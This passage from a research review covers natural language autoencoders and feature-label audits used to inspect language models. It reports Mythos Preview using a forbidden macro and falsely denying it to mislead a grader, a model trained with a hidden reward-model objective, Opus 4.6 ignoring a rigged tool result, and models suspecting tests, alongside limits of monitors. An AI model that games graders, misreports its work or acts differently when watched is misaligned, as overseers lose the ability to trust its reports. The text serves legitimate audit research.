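Paraphrasing the verbalizer's texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French hardly reduced reconstruction quality, so the verbalizer was probably not passing information in a hidden code. On five tests with known answers, the texts became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The texts generally agreed with the SAE features active on the same tokens, but they often made more specific claims than the features could support.

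To measure false statements, the team had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the NLA's claims about the input text and check them against that text. The NLA made false claims at a substantial rate throughout training. Its description of a passage about Korean historical records, for example, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

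Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to read the texts for themes, give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, check factual claims against the original passage and confirm important findings by another method. Their evidence for this advice concerns claims about the input, which a reader can check, but auditors mostly want to know what the model believed or intended, which they can't find out from the passage.

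*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why a correct theme may not be enough for an audit, which often depends on a single claim, such as whether the model meant to mislead someone. Using NLA texts from 40 conversations, a monitor model had to choose between a true account of an activation and false alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, it chose the true account in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper attributes this to reconstruction, which rewards text that distinguishes one activation from another, even if some of its claims are false.

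More training may not reduce false claims. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) made their texts more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added details that the context did not support. The original team had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. The results may differ because Chen studied Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models rather than Claude, and because an unsupported detail is not always false. A different training method, which models the whole range of activations that a text could describe, slowed the growth in unsupported details and kept the gain in usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims by changing the method. They found that scores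 on every test improved early in training, but that long training could lower performance on some auditing tasks.

### NLAs on the hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to agents auditing the model with the hidden objective. Some agents found the objective using only an NLA and conversations with the model. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response and read text that described the behaviour as one of the "known reward model biases". The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. It also added nothing when agents could search the pretraining documents alone, because searching for "reward model" led them almost immediately to the invented study.

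Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports in this exercise, and its rubric gave credit for internal evidence that the audited model recognised its own biases, so a lead could count as evidence. That is reasonable when the researchers planted the objective and know the right answer, but auditors of an ordinary model would still have to find out whether the NLA's text was true.

The verbalizer also started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the invented study, so it could have mentioned reward models even if the activation contained nothing about them. One result counts against this explanation. An NLA for a later layer often mentioned the model's particular habits but never reward models, although its verbalizer presumably started with the same knowledge.

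### Audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of two models before release. Researchers interpreted the text the NLAs wrote and looked for other evidence to support it.

| Behaviour | What the NLA text suggested | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages | The model took the user for a non-native speaker of English | Faulty training examples |
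| Opus 4.6 ignored a wrong result from a tool | It had already worked out the answer | An analysis of SAE features |
| Mythos Preview broke a rule and denied it | It was trying to mislead a grader | The false denial in its output |

The language case has the strongest support. In one conversation, Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the texts mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers untranslated, and they later found training data that matched. The NLA's texts prompted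 this guess, but anyone with access to the data could check it without the NLA. Retraining the model without those examples would test the explanation further.

In the tool case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. To check the NLA's account, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature labelled "ends in 91" contributed more than one labelled "ends in 92". The labels served as evidence here, but labels this narrow are easy to test by trying numbers with and without those endings.

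The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports their account of where the answer came from but does not test this conclusion about intent. The lack of earlier references to deception is weak evidence that the model had no such plan, because NLAs can miss what a model is thinking. In another test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the NLA's texts for nearby tokens did not mention this suspicion.

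Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are small programs that automate a task, but it used one and added a line saying it had not. The output alone shows that this line was false, but the claim that the model was trying to mislead a grader comes from the NLA. The researchers studied the same kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 with a simpler task. They asked it for an odd number while its instructions included a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward.

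They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is good evidence that the text described something that influenced the model's choice. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. An experiment on Opus 4.6 also cannot show why Mythos Preview denied using a macro.

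### Suspicion of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use, so auditors want to detect suspicions it does not express. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on using interpretability for current safety problems, cites Anthropic's earlier work on this question in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 response, used a model to grade the resulting texts, and counted the response as aware if any text referred to a test.

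Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. But the researchers and the grader both relied on the NLA's text, so their agreement is not evidence that Opus 4.6 had the suspicion.

The researchers therefore changed how likely the model was to suspect a test and checked whether their measure changed too. The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion. On 11 evaluations, making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

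The team also steered the model towards or away from representing the scenario as a test, and the measure moved in the expected direction. This is weaker evidence than the realism experiment provided, because steering directly changed the activations that the NLA read.

The measure cannot give the probability that a model suspects a test. If each text has an independent chance q of mentioning one, the share of responses counted as aware is

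1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

For a share of 20%, q would have to be only about 0.45%, or one text in 225. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Other safety assessments rely less on a model's internals. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches, all based on behaviour: fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will place researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training.

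### From audits to production monitors

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey wrote that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

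That position fits the evidence on NLAs. A monitor can use the text as a lead by sending suspicious cases for closer inspection. Treating a case as safe because the text mentions nothing suspicious would use the text as evidence, and the missed suspicions in Opus 4.6 show how that could fail. Models could also write misleading labels.

The compute needed to generate descriptions also limits how much a monitor can read. In May 2026, an NLA needed about 500 tokens to describe one activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine, and they can miss a problem in the rest even if every description they read is accurate.

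### A small label audit by hand

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how people can check labels before using them as evidence. The researchers trained SAEs on the part of a language model that scores possible next tokens. A language model then labeled each feature based on the tokens most strongly associated with it. One of the paper's authors checked the 99 labels in a group of figures. Some of these labels described the same feature.

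The author asked whether the tokens had a readable meaning and whether the feature supported the interpretation in the figure. Of the 99 labels, 85 counted as readable, including some the author considered ambiguous. The other 14 described only the form of the tokens, such as capital letters or punctuation. Only 66 of the 99 were "on-target", meaning that the feature was relevant and changed the score in the expected direction, so at least 19 readable labels did not support the interpretation.

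One such feature had "happy" and "happily" among its top tokens and slightly raised the score of "guilty" in a sentence about a jury. A label about positive emotion would describe the feature correctly but would not help explain its effect on "guilty". All eight readable labels were on-target in the paper's main example, which contrasts software bugs with insects, compared with 11 of 17 in a set of general examples, so a reader who saw only the main example would expect too much of the other labels.

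As a further check, He and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the features from their top 20 tokens without seeing the author's ratings. Its majority verdict over three runs matched the author's on 81.8% of the 99 labels, and the published counts imply a kappa of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The three runs agreed with one another on 93.4% of the 91 distinct features, so the model's judgments looked more certain when compared with each other than when compared with the author's. Where the two differed, GPT-5.6 Sol usually called the feature coherent and the author did not. The model judged only whether the tokens belonged together, so only one author checked whether each feature supported the paper's interpretation.

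## What a sample of human checks can establish

One person could check all 99 labels in *Sparse Readout Prism* because there were so few. An SAE with 16,384 features has too many to check in most audits, so auditors will usually have to rely on people checking a sample of labels against the evidence for them. A few hours of checking can put a useful upper limit on the share of wrong labels in the whole set. It is much harder to establish that a model did not do something by showing that no feature with the relevant label fired.

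### How many checks are enough

Suppose an auditor picks labels at random, the checkers never make mistakes, and every label in the sample turns out to be right. If a share p of all the labels were wrong, the chance of drawing n right ones in a row would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

The auditor can rule out an error rate of p at 95% confidence when this chance is 5% or less, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

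For p = 0.05 the formula gives 58.4, so 59 checks without a wrong label support the claim that fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong. For p = 0.01 it gives 298.1, so a limit of 1% takes 299 such checks. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If 5% or more of the labels were wrong, fewer than one in 20 samples of 59 would contain no wrong label.

If the sample contains one wrong label, the number of checks required rises by more than half. The times in the table assume 0.8 minutes per label, about how long the experts in the DECODE sessions took to decide whether a feature's labels fitted it.

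| Claim about the share of wrong labels | Checks needed if none is wrong | Checks needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 (23 minutes) | 46 (37 minutes) |
| Below 5% | 59 (47 minutes) | 93 (74 minutes) |
| Below 1% | 299 (4 hours) | 473 (6.3 hours) |

The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance. An auditor who plans 59 checks, finds one wrong label and continues to 93 checks gives a bad set of labels a second chance to pass. A set with a 5% error rate would then pass about 7.5% of the time.

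At 0.8 minutes each, checking all 16,384 labels would take about 220 hours. The full DECODE review would take longer because it has two other stages. But the experts spent those 0.8 minutes reading activating examples and automatic scores, without testing the labels on new text. If a proper test with near misses took ten minutes per label, 299 checks would take 50 hours.

Few real sets of labels would get through 59 checks without a failure. Even if only 2% of the labels were wrong, about 70% of such samples would contain at least one of them. Published failure rates are much higher than 2%, so a spot check will usually produce an estimate with a margin of error. For example, Parkhamchuk and Payne found faults in 19 of 50 labels, or 38%. The true rates compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, are the values of p for which

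|0.38 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/50)

Given the standard error of a share measured on 50 labels, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. It would take about 360 checks to reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points either way.

These calculations work only for random samples. Kim and colleagues deliberately showed their experts many ambiguous features, so the failure rate among the features judged by hand does not estimate the rate for the whole SAE.

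### When the checkers make mistakes

Crowdworkers in the image study by Oikarinen and colleagues gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even on unambiguous concepts. If people checking labels made mistakes at that rate, they would reject about 13% of the labels in a flawless set. The chance of 59 approvals in a row would then be about one in 3,700, so the auditor could not use the table above.

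The auditor can correct for this by treating the two kinds of mistake separately. Let a be the share of right labels that checkers reject, and b the share of wrong labels that they accept. If p is the true share of wrong labels, the share that the checkers reject is

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

and solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose checkers reject 60 of 300 labels, so q is 0.20, and a and b are both 0.13. The corrected error rate is 0.07 / 0.74, or about 9.5%, less than half the rate the checkers reported. Dividing by 0.74 also widens the margin of error from 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The corrected rate is sensitive to the value of a. It would be 13% if a were 0.10 and 5.6% if a were 0.16.

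The 13% may also be too low for feature labels, since recognising a lizard in a photograph is easier than judging whether a phrase fits a feature. Auditors could measure a and b by secretly mixing in labels they already know to be right or wrong. The wrong ones would have to be plausible. Almost anyone would reject a label swapped in from a random feature, so using such labels would make checkers seem to catch more mistakes than they do.

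Lenient checkers are more dangerous in a safety audit than strict ones, because their mistakes make the labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose checkers never reject a correct label but accept half of the wrong ones. Then 299 approvals in a row show only that fewer than 2% of the labels are wrong, instead of fewer than 1% if the checkers made no mistakes. If they accept 90% of the wrong ones, the limit rises to 10%.

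### Checking the labels an audit depends on

A random sample describes the whole set of labels, but an audit usually depends on a few of them. Suppose 20 of the 16,384 features have labels about deception. A random sample of 299 would miss all 20 about 69% of the time. Even if every label in the sample were right, the 1% limit would still allow up to 163 wrong labels in the full set, which could include all 20 deception labels.

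Checking those 20 labels would take 16 minutes at the experts' pace, or a little over three hours at ten minutes each. An audit should therefore check every label that its conclusion depends on, and sample the rest at random. The random sample is still useful because the auditor found the 20 features by searching the labels. If many labels elsewhere are wrong, the search probably missed some features that respond to deception because their labels don't mention it.

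The auditor should report the two results separately, because adding 20 hand-picked labels to a random sample would bias the estimate for the whole set. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes a way to choose which items people should label without this bias. The method keeps the confidence intervals valid and makes them narrower than random selection would for the same number of labels. It corrects for the uneven selection much as importance sampling did in the crowdworker study. The correction requires every item to have a known chance of selection. DECODE's experts chose from ranked lists, so nobody could reweight their judgments this way afterwards.

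### Combining a few human judgments with many machine ones

A language model can judge all 16,384 labels cheaply, but it may be too strict or too lenient. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to measure that bias on a small human-checked sample and remove it from the overall estimate.

The model first gives a verdict on every label, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right. People then check a random sample of n labels, which leaves N unchecked. The auditor takes the model's average verdict on the unchecked labels and subtracts its average error on the checked ones:

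estimate = average of f (unchecked) − average of (f − Y) (checked)

Here f is the model's verdict and Y is the human one. The 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(s²(f − Y)/n + s²(f)/N)

where s² is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies from label to label. When N is much larger than n, nearly all of the margin comes from the first term, so it depends mainly on how consistently the model and the people agree.

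Suppose the model marks 20% of the unchecked labels as wrong. Among 300 checked labels, it marks 60 as wrong and people mark 90, including 54 of the model's 60. The model's rate on the checked labels is 10 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 30%. Its margin is 4.1 points, compared with 5.2 for the 300 human judgments alone. Matching that margin without the model would take about 470 human checks. An auditor who trusted the model without correcting it would report 20% with a margin of 0.6 points, even though that estimate is about 10 points too low.

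The method requires no assumptions about how the model produces its verdicts. But its basic form does require that the checked and unchecked labels come from the same distribution and that the model be independent of the data. An auditor who adjusted the model's prompt until it matched the 300 human verdicts would break the second condition. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method and found that its intervals were valid, whereas those from an earlier method were reliable only under very strong assumptions.

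Adding a poor model's verdicts can make the estimate less precise than using human judgments alone. For example, Qwen3 and the psychologists often disagreed in the study of personality features. From the study's counts, the variance is 0.26 for the difference between their verdicts and 0.15 for the psychologists' verdicts alone. If the psychologists had judged a random sample from a much larger pool, adding Qwen3's verdicts would have widened the interval by about 30%.

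*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting how much weight the model's verdicts get. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. For Qwen3, the best weight would be about 0.28, and the interval would be about 6% narrower than with psychologists alone. With this adjustment, bad model verdicts don't make the estimate worse, but they save very little human work.

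### Deciding whether a model can replace a checker

Prediction-powered inference estimates the error rate of a whole set of labels. An auditor who wants to rely on a model's verdicts about individual labels needs to know whether the model judges as well as a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this. The test usually needs 50 to 100 items and at least three human annotators.

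The test leaves out one person at a time. On each item, it compares how well the model and the absent person agree with everyone else. Let ρ(model) be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the absent person, and ρ(person) the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, so ties count for both. The model beats that person if there is statistically significant evidence that

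ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper. After a correction for running several tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The choice can decide the result. Suppose that, of 100 labels, an expert agrees with the other experts better than the model does on 15, the model agrees with them better on 10, and the two tie on 75. The model counts as beating the expert if ε is 0.2 (p ≈ 0.002) but not if it is 0.1 (p ≈ 0.16). The suggested ε is largest for experts because their time is the most expensive. In a safety audit, avoiding a wrong verdict may matter more than saving an expert's time, and Calderon and colleagues accept the harm from mistakes as a reason to choose a different ε.

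A useless model can also pass the test when one answer is very common. Suppose three experts all agree that 5 of 100 labels are wrong. A model that approves every label will tie with each expert on 95 labels and lose on 5, and it passes even with ε at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and offer a version that gives rare answers more weight. The 5 wrong labels together would then count as much as the 95 right ones, and the model would fail. That version is the better choice for finding a model to check mostly good labels.

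They also recommend a separate test for each domain. A model that is good at judging labels about programming may be bad at judging labels about deception, and a combined test could hide the difference.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for projects in which different people judge different items. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human judgments each, replaces one of the three with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the model passes if there is good evidence that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale like kappa's, because even random answers can pass when people barely agree.

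The best evidence that this test works comes from a set of images with known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompting technique were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across 20 datasets, models using the default prompting technique passed in 71 of 201 cases, and results depended strongly on the task. None of the tasks involved feature labels, so auditors would have to run the test on their own labels.

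### Claims that a feature fired and claims that none did

An auditor can check the claim "this feature tracks deception" directly by comparing where the feature fires in deceptive passages and in similar passages that are not deceptive. If the claim is about the model's own deception, the auditor should also change the feature's value and observe the output. The arithmetic of spot checks applies to passages too. If the feature fires on all 59 randomly drawn deceptive passages, it probably misses fewer than 5% of such passages.

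The claim "no deception feature fired" is much harder to support, because it also depends on features that the auditor never looked at. The labels must not overlook any relevant features, and the features must not miss relevant text. As a hypothetical example, suppose each deceptive passage has exactly one feature that ought to respond to it. In 80% of cases that feature's label mentions deception, so the auditor is watching it. Each watched feature fires on 70% of the passages it should. The auditor then notices

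0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

or 56% of the deceptive passages, and misses the other 44%. Both rates are invented. The 30% miss rate is within the range that Karne measured near the end of Gemma-3-27B, from 7% on reworded English to 35% on Cyrillic Serbian.

Suppose further that 10% of transcripts contain one deceptive passage and that the watched features never fire on the other 90%. If nothing fires on a transcript, the chance that it contains deception falls from 10% to 4.7%. This helps in deciding which transcripts to read first, but it would be a weak basis for declaring a model honest.

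Several features may respond to the same passage, which would reduce the number of passages the auditor misses. If two features each failed independently 44% of the time, the auditor would miss only about 19% of the passages. But features can fail for the same reason. Karne found that features missed Cyrillic Serbian more often than Latin-script Serbian in every topic category, so a second deception feature might well miss the same Cyrillic passage as the first. Karne also warns that a feature labelled "deception" might work mainly in English without the label indicating this.

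Auditors can measure the combined effect of both problems by adding known deceptive passages to the transcripts and counting how many make a watched feature fire. They can also look for overlooked features without relying on labels, by running deceptive and ordinary passages through the model and listing every feature that fires more often on the deceptive ones. People would then check those features' labels by hand. This is a far better way to find a few overlooked features than checking a random sample of labels.

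### Errors that larger samples do not fix

Checking four times as many labels halves the margin of error but does not remove mistakes that all the checkers share, such as approving "the word 'stop'" for the feature that fires only after "don't" or "won't". Prediction-powered inference does not correct these mistakes because it treats the human verdicts as correct, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with people. If a model and its human checkers make the same mistakes, prediction-powered inference will give a narrow interval around the wrong rate, and the model will pass Omar and colleagues' test.

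A random sample also supports conclusions only about the kind of material it came from. Checks on English web text, for instance, put no limit on how often a feature fails in Serbian. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some cases where the checked and unchecked data differ, but not all. Auditors can repeat the checks on a new kind of text once they know about it, but they cannot sample text that the model has yet to encounter or write. A model might deceive people in a way that none of the test passages resemble.
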